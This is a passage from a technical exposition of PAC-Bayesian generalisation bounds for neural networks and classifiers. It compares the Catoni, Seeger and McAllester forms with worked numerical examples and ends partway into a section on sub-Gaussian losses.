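The trained prior lowers the certificate by reducing the divergence to nearly zero and by making the network more accurate, because a posterior tied to random weights cannot move far enough from them to fit well. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues showed the effect on accuracy by giving the divergence less weight when training with the random prior. The convolutional network's test error fell from 5.1% to 3.1%, but its certificate rose from 21.7% to 28.2%.

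In an earlier attempt, in 2018, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy trained the prior on the same data they used to compute the certificate. They used differential privacy to limit the influence of any single example and added a term to the bound to account for the reuse. On the fully connected MNIST network, their best certificate was 21%, for a classifier with a test error of 12%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues object that the privacy argument held only for an infinitely long training run.

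To measure how much the PAC-Bayesian part adds once the prior is trained, we can compare its bound with the one we get by stopping there and using the remaining data as an ordinary test set. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* compares the two for 14 published certificates, and the test-set bound is lower in 13 of them. For the convolutional MNIST network, the test-set bound is 1.2% and the PAC-Bayesian bound is 1.6%. For a 15-layer CIFAR-10 network with a prior trained on 70% of the data, they are 15.6% and 16.7%.

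The comparison is partly hypothetical because it uses each prior network's published test error in place of its error on the certification data. It also uses sizes of 30,000 and 18,000 images for the CIFAR-10 certification sets, which actually had 25,000 and 15,000. Correcting the sizes raises the test-set bounds by less than 0.1 percentage points and reverses none of the results. So a test-set bound is usually the better choice for someone who only wants an error bound for a network trained this way. The PAC-Bayesian certificate is worth computing when the second part of the data improves the predictor substantially, and the tiny divergences in the table show that it hardly did here.

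### A prior that favours short descriptions

A prior based on description length doesn't require splitting the data. Under this prior, each bit of a predictor's description adds about ln 2 to the divergence. Since the posterior is a point mass, ρ(r) can also be computed without sampling.

Suppose that a compressed network takes 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, and errs on 5% of n = 50,000 training examples. The divergence is 8,000 × 0.693 = 5,545, and with ε = 0.01 the complexity term A is 5,550. The exact form is smallest near λ = 83,300, where it gives

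[1 − exp(−(83,300 × 0.05 + 5,550)/50,000)] / [1 − exp(−83,300/50,000)] = 0.218.

The Hoeffding form gives a bound of 0.286 with the λ that minimizes it. Catoni's bound is still 0.218 when we use the version that holds simultaneously for all λ and add 19 bits to mark where the description ends. Not knowing λ in advance has a negligible effect because the divergence is so large.

Compressing to 4,000 bits without losing accuracy would lower the certificate to 0.156. Compression usually reduces accuracy, however, and λ determines how many bits must be removed to offset a given increase in training error. Near the best λ here, removing 1,200 bits offsets an increase of one percentage point.

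*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. According to Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the paper used a special case of a bound from Catoni's monograph. It certified an error rate of at most 96.5% on ImageNet, where random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time, and at most 46% on MNIST.

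In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compressed networks much further, partly by training them within a low-dimensional subspace of the weights. They reduced the description of the MNIST network from 6.23 to 0.38 kilobytes and the certificate from 46% to 11.55%. For ImageNet, the description shrank from 358 to 46.3 kilobytes, but the certificate fell only to 94.1%. Lamb and colleagues report that this work used Catoni's bound with a fixed λ.

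The ImageNet bound of 94.1% is weak mainly because the compressed network is inaccurate. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so 46.3 kilobytes comes to a divergence of 0.2 per image. If the network had made no training errors, the exact form would have given a bound of about 18%. A bound of 94.1% implies that the network errs on roughly 74% of its training images.

Lotfi and others later applied the method to language models, certifying how well a model predicts the next token. The lowest recent certificates for models with billions of parameters appear to be those of Lamb and colleagues, from November 2026. Their guard models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and choose between only two answers, which is a much easier task than ImageNet. The description covers only what fine-tuning changed, because the pre-trained model is fixed in advance and counts as part of the decoder.

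Lamb and colleagues used four data sets with between 792 and 300,567 examples. On the largest, BeaverTails, the certificates for their most compact method, LoRA-GT, ranged from 16.9% to 22.6% across five guard models, at 95% confidence and with the bound for all λ. Standard LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small add-on matrices, needed between 0.8 and 28 million bits on the same data, and its certificate was 100%. LoRA-GT's test error was between 2.1 and 6.7 percentage points higher than standard LoRA's.

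The description length matters less as the sample grows. For the 80-bit adaptation described earlier, with an assumed training error of 17%, the bound exceeds the training error by 19 percentage points with 792 examples but by only 0.8 points with 300,567. Consistent with this, Lamb and colleagues varied the precision of the stored numbers and found that two bits per number gave the best average certificates on the two small data sets, and four bits on the two large ones, where accuracy mattered more than length.

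On BeaverTails, an ordinary test set would work just as well. With 30,000 examples held out, it would bound an error of 17% to within about half a percentage point. The method is more attractive for small data sets, where holding out a tenth of the examples would leave very few to test on.

The approach requires the pre-trained model to be independent of the certification data. If the labelled examples were in its training data, the prior would depend on the sample and the certificate would be invalid. Lamb and colleagues know of no such overlap, but outsiders can seldom check a commercial model's training data.

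The same calculation applies when the model is fixed and we search for a good prompt. Prompts are discrete, but there are very many of them. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) warns that uninformative priors over prompts can make the bound vacuous on small samples. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a uniform prior, a posterior concentrated on one 50-token prompt has a divergence of 50 × ln 100,000 ≈ 576 from the prior, which is far too large for a few hundred examples. If the prior gave each token of that prompt a probability of one in ten, the divergence would fall to about 115.

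### Localisation

A held-out prior gets close to the good predictors, but the data used to build it are no longer available for the bound. Catoni's localisation gets close without setting data aside, at least in theory. It uses the prior from the local bounds described earlier, written π_β here. The density of π_β relative to π is proportional to exp(−βR(θ)), so it favours predictors with a low true risk.

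A simple version of the argument uses the Gibbs posterior with λ = β, written ρ_β. Its density is proportional to exp(−βr), so it is close to π_β whenever r is close to R. Writing out the divergence between them, and applying Jensen's inequality to the normalising constants, gives

E KL(ρ_β‖π_β) ≤ β E[ρ_β(R) − ρ_β(r)].

The right-hand side is β times the quantity that we want to bound, the average gap between true and empirical risk. Now take the Hoeffding bound in expectation, with π_β as the prior and λ = 2β. The gap is at most β/(4n) plus half of itself, and therefore

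E[ρ_β(R) − ρ_β(r)] ≤ β/(2n).

The bound no longer contains the divergence. With n = 1000 and β = 100, the average gap is at most 0.05 for any original prior and any number of model parameters.

Localisation has seen little use for neural networks. This may be because the result is strong only when β is small compared with n, while a network with a vague prior needs a large β before the Gibbs posterior fits the data. In the example from the discussion of λ, where the good predictors had prior mass e⁻²⁰⁰, the posterior put much of its mass on them only once λ exceeded n. At β = n, the bound on the gap is 0.5.

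For a posterior ρ other than ρ_β, a computable bound has to replace the true risk R with the empirical risk r in the localised prior. The bound then contains the divergence from ρ to the Gibbs posterior, which includes ln Z, where Z is the Gibbs posterior's normalising constant. Estimating Z by drawing networks from the prior doesn't work, because rare networks with low error dominate the average and the draws will almost certainly miss them.

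Guy Lever and colleagues published a bound with a prior of this kind in 2013, and Dziugaite and Roy evaluated it on the MNIST networks from their 2018 experiment. The bound on test error was 26% for a network with a test error of 12%, and 100% for a network with a test error of 6%. Alquier adds that researchers later rediscovered a simplified version of the technique as "mutual information bounds".

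### How much prior weight a certificate requires

Since the Gibbs posterior attains the minimum, the lowest possible value of the Hoeffding form for a given λ is

−(ln Z)/λ + λ/(8n) + ln(1/ε)/λ.

The prior and the data affect this value only through Z, the prior average of exp(−λr). So the best certificate depends only on the distribution of training error over predictors drawn from the prior. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* proves this for most PAC-Bayesian bounds. Two models with different architectures and different data get the same best certificate if their distributions of training error under the prior are the same.

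To certify a true risk of at most G, we need Z ≥ exp(−λG + λ²/(8n))/ε. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4nG, where it equals exp(−2G²n)/ε. Since exp(−λr) is tiny unless r is small, Z can be this large only if the prior puts enough weight on predictors with low training error. More precisely, by the paper's theorem, for any α between 0 and 1, the prior must give weight at least α exp(−2G²n)/ε to predictors whose training error is at most G/(1 − α). G is the certified error rate, not the gap between true and empirical risk.

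The paper applies this to a 1.5% certificate for MNIST, with n = 60,000 and ε = 0.035. With α = 0.1, the prior must put a weight of at least 5 × 10⁻¹² on predictors with a training error below about 1.7%. The paper shows how demanding this is with a hypothetical prior that already sorts the images perfectly into single-digit groups and only assigns the groups' labels at random. With one group per digit, and each label used once, the assignment is correct with probability 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is enough. With two groups per digit and labels chosen independently, the probability is about 10⁻²⁰, which is too small.

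These numbers come from the Hoeffding form, which is very loose at low risk. The paper acknowledges that a tighter bound would require less prior weight on good predictors, and the exact form requires far less. For posteriors without training errors, the exact form is 1 − exp(−A/n), which stays below 1.5% as long as A is at most 907. A prior weight of e⁻⁹⁰³ on error-free predictors is then enough. The prior with two groups per digit easily meets this requirement, and so does one with ten groups per digit, which guesses everything correctly with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, or e⁻²³⁰. If the good predictors err on 1% of the training images, the required weight is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. The figure of 5 × 10⁻¹² therefore reflects the looseness of the Hoeffding form more than a limit on what PAC-Bayesian bounds can certify.

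Whatever the values of these constants, a bound that depends only on the distribution of training errors under the prior cannot explain why that distribution is favourable. With a held-out prior, the certificate confirms that the network at the prior's centre already does well on data it was not trained on, but does not explain why.

Compression priors have a better claim to explain generalisation, because the user fixes them before seeing any data. Lotfi and colleagues argue that their tight bounds help explain it. *Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures for deep learning, disputes this on two grounds. First, the bounds allow a large training error in the compressed network, although the original network often has almost none, so they may instead measure the quality of the compression scheme. Second, the divergence hardly changes as the training set grows, whereas a good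 measure of generalisation should reflect how the difficulty of the problem changes with the amount of data.

The first objection applies to the ImageNet certificate, because a network that misclassifies about 74% of its training images reveals little about one that fits them. The objection has less force when the compressed network is accurate. Suppose the earlier 8,000-bit network, which has a training error of 5% on 50,000 examples, was trained on a two-class task. If the labels were coin tosses, the probability that any of the roughly 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions would fit them so well would be below e⁻¹⁹⁰⁰⁰. The network must therefore have found a real regularity in the data rather than memorised the labels. The certificate does not explain why gradient descent finds networks that compress so well, and it covers only the compressed network.

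## Comparison with the bounds of McAllester and Seeger

Catoni's bound and Seeger's, which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used for their certificates, are special cases of the same general theorem. With the best λ, Catoni's bound differs from Seeger's only by a logarithmic term. McAllester's older square-root bound is looser than both, but it is simple enough to compute on a pocket calculator.

### Two bounds without λ

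McAllester's 1999 bound has no parameter to choose. With probability at least 1 − ε, every posterior ρ satisfies

ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + √([KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/ε) + (5/2) ln n + 8] / (2n − 1)).

In the running example (n = 1000, ρ(r) = 0.2, KL = 10, ε = 0.01), the expression in square brackets is 39.9 and the bound is 0.341. The terms (5/2) ln n and 8, which depend on neither the posterior nor the confidence level, contribute 25.3 of the 39.9. Later proofs reduced them. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) has a version with [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2n/ε)]/(2n) under the root, which makes the bound 0.305.

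Seeger's bound measures the gap between the two risks with the binary kl,

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)],

which is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. It is zero when p = q and grows as p moves away from q. With probability at least 1 − ε, every posterior satisfies

kl(ρ(r)‖ρ(R)) ≤ [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/ε)] / n.

Seeger and Langford proved inequalities of this form with a larger logarithm, and the constant 2√n comes from Maurer. The earlier version had ln(2n) in place of ln(2√n) and n − 1 in place of n. In the running example, the change lowers the bound from 0.292 to 0.284. Maurer calls the improvement unspectacular but points out that it lets the same bound hold with higher confidence. With n = 10,000, a bound that the earlier version gave with a failure probability of 1/100 now holds with a failure probability below 1/10,000.

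This bound has several names. Many papers call it the "PAC-Bayes-kl bound", while Hellström and Guedj (2023), in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, call it the MLS bound, after Maurer, Langford and Seeger. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) credits the inequality to Catoni and Maurer, so Catoni's name beside a binary kl probably refers to this bound and not the exact form.

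### From the inequality to a number

The inequality bounds kl(ρ(r)‖ρ(R)). The resulting upper bound on ρ(R) is the largest p for which kl(ρ(r)‖p) does not exceed the right-hand side. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) calls this p the upper inverse of the binary kl. It has no simple formula, but bisection finds it quickly because kl(q‖p) increases from 0 to infinity as p goes from q to 1.

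In the running example, the right-hand side is (10 + 8.75)/1000 = 0.01875 and the search starts with the interval from 0.2 to 1. At the midpoint, kl(0.2‖0.6) = 0.335, which is too large, so the answer lies below 0.6. The next midpoints, 0.4 and 0.3, also give values that are too large (0.092 and 0.026). At 0.25 the value is 0.007, so the answer lies between 0.25 and 0.3. Twenty halvings locate the answer, about 0.2843, to within a millionth, and Newton's method needs fewer steps. Reporting the upper end of the last interval ensures that rounding does not invalidate the bound.

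The inequality also gives a lower limit on the true risk. The smallest p that satisfies it is 0.130, so on the same 99% of samples the true risk is at least 13.0%. The exact form with a positive λ gives only an upper limit.

A user who wants a formula can replace the binary kl by something smaller and easier to invert. The slope of kl(q‖p) in p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), and therefore

kl(q‖p) = the integral from q to p of (t − q)/(t(1 − t)) dt.

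Since t(1 − t) is never more than 1/4, the integral is at least 2(p − q)². This is Pinsker's inequality. Substituting it into Seeger's bound gives

ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + √([KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/ε)] / (2n)),

which is 0.297 in the running example. Papers often call this McAllester's bound too. *Bound to Disagree* (2026), for example, credits it to McAllester's 2003 paper, as tightened by Maurer. Apart from the extra ln(2√n) under the root, it is what the Hoeffding form gives at its best λ, and it has the same weakness. Both replace the variance of a coin flip by 1/4, whatever the error rate.

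### One theorem, three choices of a function

Germain and colleagues obtain all three bounds from a single theorem. Let D(q, p) be any convex function of an empirical risk q and a true risk p. With probability at least 1 − ε, every posterior satisfies

D(ρ(r), ρ(R)) ≤ [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(M/ε)] / n,

where M is the expectation of exp(nD(r(θ), R(θ))) over the sample and over θ drawn from the prior. The proof uses the same steps as Catoni's, with the convexity of D in place of that of Φ. The user has to find a D that separates the two risks sharply and whose M has a known limit.

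| D(q, p) | Limit on M | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2(p − q)² | 2√n | square-root bound |
| kl(q‖p) | 2√n | Seeger's |
| (λ/n)[Φ(p) − q] | 1 | Catoni's exact form |

Catoni's function has M = 1 for the zero-one loss, because Φ was built to cancel the exponential moment exactly. For the binary kl, a different cancellation takes place. A predictor with true risk R makes k errors with probability C(n,k) Rᵏ(1 − R)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k examples from n. With k errors, exp(n·kl(k/n‖R)) is (k/n)ᵏ(1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ divided by Rᵏ(1 − R)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. In the product R disappears, and what remains is

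M = ξ(n) = the sum over k from 0 to n of C(n,k) (k/n)ᵏ (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Each term is the probability of k heads in n tosses of the coin that makes k heads most likely. Langford's earlier version bounded each term by 1, and so the sum by n + 1. But most terms are of order 1/√n, and Maurer used Stirling's formula to show that the sum is at most about √(πn/2) + 2. For n = 1000 this is 41.6, while the simpler bound 2√n is 63.2. Using 41.6 instead of 63.2 lowers the running example's bound only from 0.284 to 0.283.

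By Pinsker's inequality, 2(p − q)² never exceeds the binary kl, so the same M works for the squared difference. Applying the general theorem directly therefore gives the same square-root bound as applying Pinsker's inequality to Seeger's bound.

### Catoni's function at its best λ

Proposition 2.1 of Germain and colleagues connects the last two rows of the table. For 0 ≤ q ≤ p < 1, the largest value of Catoni's function over all λ is exactly the binary kl. To prove it, write x for λ/n, so that the function becomes

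f(x) = −ln(1 − p[1 − exp(−x)]) − xq.

Suppose first that 0 < q < p. The derivative is

f′(x) = p·exp(−x)/(1 − p + p·exp(−x)) − q.

The fraction decreases as x grows, so f is concave on the whole real line and has its maximum where f′(x) = 0. Solving this for exp(−x) gives

exp(−x) = q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q)).

Since p > q, the right-hand side is below 1 and x is positive. At this x, the expression inside the first logarithm of f is

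1 − p + q(1 − p)/(1 − q) = (1 − p)/(1 − q).

Substituting both results into f, we get

f(x) = ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] − q ln[p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))] = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)],

which is kl(q‖p). If q = p, both sides are zero, with the maximum at x = 0. If q = 0, f keeps rising with x and approaches −ln(1 − p) = kl(0‖p), so the best λ is infinite.

The running example agrees with the formula. With q = 0.2 and p = 0.2738, the best x is ln[(0.2738 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.7262)] = 0.411. This corresponds to λ = 411, where the exact form has its minimum of 0.2738. Solving the binary kl equation with the plain complexity term, kl(0.2‖p) = 14.6/1000, for p also gives 0.2738.

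So the only difference between the two bounds is that Seeger's holds at the best λ for every posterior but adds ln(2√n) (4.15 in the example) to the complexity term, while Catoni's adds nothing but needs a λ fixed in advance. The tightness of Catoni's bound depends on that choice, but at n = 1000 a λ within a factor of 1.7 of the best value is enough, since every fixed λ between about 241 and 696 gives a value below the binary kl bound's 0.284. The version of the exact form that holds for all λ, which Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues stated, is therefore Seeger's bound written another way. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* lists a Seeger–Langford bound and a uniform Catoni bound as separate lemmas, but with the same logarithm they would give the same upper limit.

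A fixed λ does badly when the divergence varies a great deal from sample to sample. Foong and colleagues work out a case with n = 30 and ε = 0.1 in which the training error is always one half, and the divergence is 1 on half of the samples and 100 on the rest. No single λ suits both. The best one gives an average bound of 0.943, while the binary kl gives 0.887. (The paper prints 0.836, apparently a slip, since its formula gives 0.861 even without the logarithm.)

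Catoni returned to the comparison in *PAC-bayes bounds for supervised classification* (2015), a chapter in a volume honouring Alexey Chervonenkis. The chapter combines Seeger's approach with Catoni's own for the zero-one loss, and applies the result to new margin bounds for support vector machines.

### The numbers at high and low training error

The table keeps n = 1000, KL = 10 and ε = 0.01 and varies only the training error.

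| Bound | ρ(r) = 0.2 | ρ(r) = 0.02 | ρ(r) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact form, λ fixed in advance near its best value | 0.274 | 0.054 | 0.0145 |
| Binary kl with ln(2√n) | 0.284 | 0.060 | 0.0186 |
| Square root from Pinsker's inequality | 0.297 | 0.117 | 0.097 |
| McAllester's 1999 constants | 0.341 | 0.161 | 0.141 |

The square-root bounds add the same amount to every training error. At a training error of 20%, this loosens the bound only a little, because Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact when the risk is close to one half and still fairly tight at 20%. At zero training error, the square-root bound is more than five times as large as the binary kl bound.

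The gap also widens with the sample size. When p is close to a positive q, the integral above is approximately (p − q)²/(2q(1 − q)). The distance between the bound and the training error is then about √(2q(1 − q)A′/n), where A′ = KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/ε), and it shrinks like 1/√n. At q = 0, the binary kl is −ln(1 − p), which is close to p for small p. The bound is then 1 − exp(−A′/n), or about A′/n, which shrinks like 1/n.

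Suppose the sample grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples while the divergence stays at 10. With no training errors, the binary kl bound falls from 0.0186 to 0.0002, a factor of about 100, while the square-root version falls from 0.097 to 0.010, a factor of about ten. With a training error of 20%, the difference between the binary kl bound and the training error falls from 0.084 to 0.008, also a factor of about ten, so the binary kl bound no longer has the faster rate.

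The change between the two regimes is gradual. The formula without λ from Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, ρ(r) + A′/n + √(2ρ(r)A′/n), contains both a fast-rate term, A′/n, and a slow-rate term, √(2ρ(r)A′/n). These terms are equal when the number of training errors, nρ(r), is half of A′. In the example that is about nine errors, so the slow-rate term is already larger for a classifier with 20 errors on 1000 examples. A neural network with a divergence in the thousands can make many more errors before the slow-rate term becomes larger.

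### Minimising a bound during training

For a fixed λ, Catoni's bound is the easiest to train on, since minimising it means minimising λρ(r) + KL(ρ‖π). Seeger's binary kl bound is harder to minimise because it is only an implicit function of ρ(r) and the divergence, and in general it isn't convex in ρ. But it needs only one run, while the user has to minimise Catoni's objective again for every λ they want to try. For Gaussian posteriors over linear classifiers, neither objective is convex, but Germain and colleagues found that the binary kl bound tended to have only one local minimum, so they ran gradient descent on it only once.

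The gradient of the binary kl bound shows how close the two problems are. If p is the current value of the bound and q the training error, a small change in the posterior changes p in proportion to

the change in KL(ρ‖π) + n ln[p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))] × the change in ρ(r).

The coefficient of the change in ρ(r) is the best λ from Proposition 2.1. Gradient descent on Seeger's bound is therefore gradient descent on Catoni's objective, with λ reset to its best value at every step. In the running example, the best λ is 463, so lowering the training error by one percentage point offsets an increase of 4.63 in the divergence. Tuning λ this way is valid because Seeger's bound includes the term ln(2√n).

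Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, gave up some tightness for a bound with explicit update rules. They start from a known refinement of Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p) for p > q, which is stronger when p is below 1/4. (It follows from the integral above, because t(1 − t) ≤ p for every t up to p.) Seeger's bound then implies that p − q ≤ √(2pA′/n). For any c > 0, the square root is at most cp/2 + A′/(cn), because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. Collecting the terms in p gives, for all posteriors and all c between 0 and 2 at once,

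ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r)/(1 − c/2) + A′/(c(1 − c/2)n).

Here c plays the part of λ/n, and Thiemann and colleagues write λ for it. For fixed c the best posterior is the Gibbs posterior with λ = cn, and for a fixed posterior the best c is

c = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 2nρ(r)/A′)).

The user alternates between the two formulas. No step can raise the bound, so the procedure converges. It may reach only a local minimum, because the bound is not convex in ρ and c together. Thiemann and colleagues prove that the bound has only one minimum under certain conditions. In all their experiments it had only one minimum even when those conditions failed, and the resulting classifiers predicted about as well as support vector machines tuned by cross-validation.

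In the running example, the best c is 0.35 and the bound is 0.307, which is looser than Pinsker's 0.297 because the risk is above 1/4. The bound is tighter than Pinsker's when the training error is 2% (0.072 compared with 0.117) and when there are no training errors (0.0375 compared with 0.097). *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) fixes c at 1, which makes the bound 2ρ(r) + 2A′/n. This value of c is the best choice when there are no training errors, but it gives a bound of 0.4375 when the training error is 20%.

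The loss of tightness matters little, because the user can still compute the final certificate for the resulting posterior from the binary kl.

### Certificates, small samples and hand calculation

The binary kl bound is a good default for a final certificate because it has no λ to tune. With a good advance guess at λ, the exact form of Catoni's bound can be tighter, using either a fixed λ or a short grid. The choice hardly matters when the divergence is in the thousands, as it is for the compressed networks.

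On small samples the logarithm matters much more. At n = 30 and ε = 0.1 it is 2.4, slightly more than the 2.3 that comes from the confidence level. With a training error of 2% and a divergence of 1, one of the cases that Foong and colleagues study, the binary kl bound is 0.232 and the exact form at its best λ, about 67, is 0.161. Any fixed λ from 21 to 230 gives a smaller bound than the binary kl here, so even a rough guess at λ is better than covering all values.

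Foong and colleagues tested this on artificial classification problems with a single input variable and 30 or 60 examples each. They used 80,000 such problems to train a neural network to produce a prior and a posterior, and to choose λ. The bounds on 1,024 fresh problems were valid because λ did not depend on the data in those problems. Catoni's bound was clearly lower than the binary kl bound. With 40% of each data set used for the prior, it was also slightly lower than any bound they got from a held-out test set with the Chernoff formula, which is the binary kl inequality for a single predictor without the logarithm.

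The binomial tail bound on a test set gave the lowest error guarantee, but for a worse predictor. When each method used 40% of the data in its first stage, the test-set predictor had roughly double the true error of the PAC-Bayesian one, which could learn from all the examples. Holding out a test set therefore makes sense here for a user who needs the lowest provable error bound, but not for one who cares more about accurate predictions.

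For hand calculation, the Pinsker version is enough when the training error is around 20% or more. Below that, the formula without λ is better and has only one more term.

### Whether another function can do better

Germain's theorem allows any convex D, but Foong and colleagues showed that none beats the binary kl by a wide margin. For given values of ρ(r), the divergence, n and ε, no choice of D gives a bound below the one from the binary kl without its logarithm. By Proposition 2.1, Catoni's exact form gives this same limit at its best λ. The limit is 0.2738 in the running example, so no D could improve on Seeger's bound there by more than about one percentage point.

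A short version of the argument uses the fact that a convex D is the upper envelope of the planes that lie below it. Take one such plane, aq + bp − c, and let M now be the largest exponential moment of D over all true risks. For a predictor with zero-one loss and true risk p, the exponential moment of the plane is exp(n(bp − c)) × (1 − p + p·exp(a))ⁿ. The plane lies below D, so this is at most M. Taking logarithms, dividing by n and adding aq to both sides gives

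aq + bp − c ≤ (ln M)/n + aq − ln(1 − p + p·exp(a)).

The last two terms are Catoni's function with λ/n = −a, so together they are at most kl(q‖p). Since this holds for every plane, D(q, p) ≤ kl(q‖p) + (ln M)/n. The ln M term in the bound therefore offsets any gain from using D instead of the binary kl.

The result leaves open whether a valid bound can reach the limit on random data, where nobody knows the best λ in advance. Foong and colleagues call the binary kl bound without its logarithm the "conjectured" bound, because nobody had proved it valid for all posteriors, a question Langford posed in 2002. Foong and colleagues searched numerically for good functions D, using a small convex neural network to represent D. In one mixture of two cases, the learned function gave a lower average bound than both the binary kl and the best fixed λ, so the binary kl is not optimal as it stands. In simple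 mixtures, the learned functions came very close to the limit. In harder ones, the optimisation was difficult, and one possible reason they give is that the limit may be unattainable.

Maurer had already explained why the usual proof cannot remove the logarithm. For the zero-one loss, the exponential moment of n·kl is at least √n whatever the true risk, so a sharper estimate of this moment can only improve the constant. Maurer concluded that a proof without the logarithm, if one exists, "would have to follow a completely different path". Some earlier bounds reduced or removed the dependence on n, but they multiplied the divergence by a constant above 1, which usually gives a worse bound.

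For averages over samples, the logarithm disappears because the average training error and the average divergence are fixed numbers. The best λ for them is therefore fixed too, and using it requires no correction. Hellström and Guedj proved that the binary kl without the logarithm is then valid and the best possible choice within the general theorem. In *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026) reach the same kind of bound by starting from Catoni's function, and note that starting directly from the binary kl gives a weaker result.

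Later work has improved special cases of the bounds that hold with high probability. Hellström and Guedj replace ln(2√n) with a term that depends on the data, ln[(π²/3)(1 + m)²], where π ≈ 3.14 and m is the smaller of nρ(r) and the divergence. With no training errors, m is 0 and the term equals 1.19, which lowers the bound in the table from 0.0186 to 0.0157. At n = 1000, the new term is smaller than ln(2√n) only if m is below about 3.4. In the running example m is 10, and the bound rises from 0.284 to 0.289.

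Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, remove the logarithm for single predictors from a finite set with a uniform prior. With 50 predictors, n = 1000 and ε = 0.025, this reduces the total complexity from 11.7 to 7.6. But their bound then matches the one given by the union bound, so the result does not help with posteriors that spread their weight over several predictors.

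The general theorem uses only the average loss. Jang, Jun and colleagues (2023), in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting*, obtain a more substantial improvement by using every individual loss. They imagine a gambler who bets on whether each loss will fall above or below a proposed mean. If the proposed mean is correct, the game is fair and the gambler is unlikely to get rich. A proposed mean is therefore implausible if some fixed betting strategy would have won a fortune against it. With probability at least 1 − ε, the logarithm of the best strategy's winnings, averaged over ρ, is at most KL(ρ‖π) + ln(b√n/ε) for a constant b, simultaneously for all sample sizes n.

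For losses of 0 or 1, the logarithm of those winnings is exactly n times the binary kl between r(θ) and the proposed mean, so there is little to gain. For other losses the gain can be large. In the earlier example, where every loss is exactly 0.2, the exact form gave 27.4%, while the betting bound with b = 2 gives about 21.5% because it accounts for the lack of variation in the losses. Jang and colleagues recover Maurer's inequality by relaxing theirs. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024) obtains a strictly better bound by replacing the KL divergence with a different measure of the distance between prior and posterior.

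None of these results proves the conjectured bound for arbitrary posteriors. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, from October 2026, still starts from the inequality with ln(2√n).

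## Unbounded losses and the sub-Gaussian condition

Squared error, absolute error and cross-entropy have no upper limit, but the bounds so far require losses between 0 and 1. Catoni's proof uses that range only in step 1, to bound the exponential moment of R(θ) − r(θ) for a fixed predictor. *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses* (2024) calls this moment the main challenge for unbounded losses, because it is hard to bound without an assumption about how often large losses occur. The usual assumption is that the loss is sub-Gaussian.

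### The definition and the bound

A random quantity X is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² if, for every real t,

E exp(t(X − EX)) ≤ exp(σ²t²/2).

A Gaussian variable with variance σ² satisfies this with equality, so the condition means that large deviations of X are about as rare as a Gaussian's. By Hoeffding's lemma, any variable confined to an interval of length C satisfies it with σ² = C²/4. The proxy is never smaller than the variance, but it can be much larger. For example, a coin flip with success probability 0.02 has variance 0.0196, but its smallest valid proxy is 0.123.

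Suppose that the loss of every predictor θ is sub-Gaussian with the same σ². Then R(θ) − r(θ) is the sum of n independent terms (R(θ) − Xᵢ)/n, where Xᵢ is the loss on example i. Applying the definition to each term with t = −λ/n and multiplying gives

E exp(λ[R(θ) − r(θ)]) ≤ exp(n · σ²(λ/n)²/2) = exp(λ²σ²/(2n)).

The remaining steps are the same as for the Hoeffding form. For a fixed λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − ε, every posterior ρ satisfies

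ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + λσ²/(2n) + A/λ.

For losses between 0 and 1, σ² = 1/4 and the middle term becomes λ/(8n), as in the Hoeffding form. The sum of the two penalty terms is smallest at λ = √(2nA)/σ, where it equals σ√(2A/n). With n = 1000 and A = 14.6, as in the running example, the sum is 0.171σ, in the same units as the loss.

λ must still be fixed in advance. The bound in Guedj and Pujol's *Still No Free Lunches* (2021) violates this condition, but using a grid of λ values repairs it and adds the usual union-bound term. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give a version without λ for any loss whose log exponential moment has a known upper bound, which includes sub-Gaussian losses.

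At least one online copy of Alquier's tutorial has a misprint in the sub-Gaussian bound, Theorem 5.1. The tutorial defines the condition with exp(Ct²) on the right, so its C is σ²/2 and the middle term should be λC/n, not the printed λC²/n. For losses between 0 and 1, C is 1/8, so the printed term is an eighth of the correct one. In the running example, the misprinted formula falls to 0.230 at λ = 967, while the correct one never goes below 0.2855. When C is above 1, the printed term is too large. The error can be found by checking units, because C is measured in squared units of loss and λ in inverse units of loss, so only λC/n has the units of a loss.

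### Checking the condition

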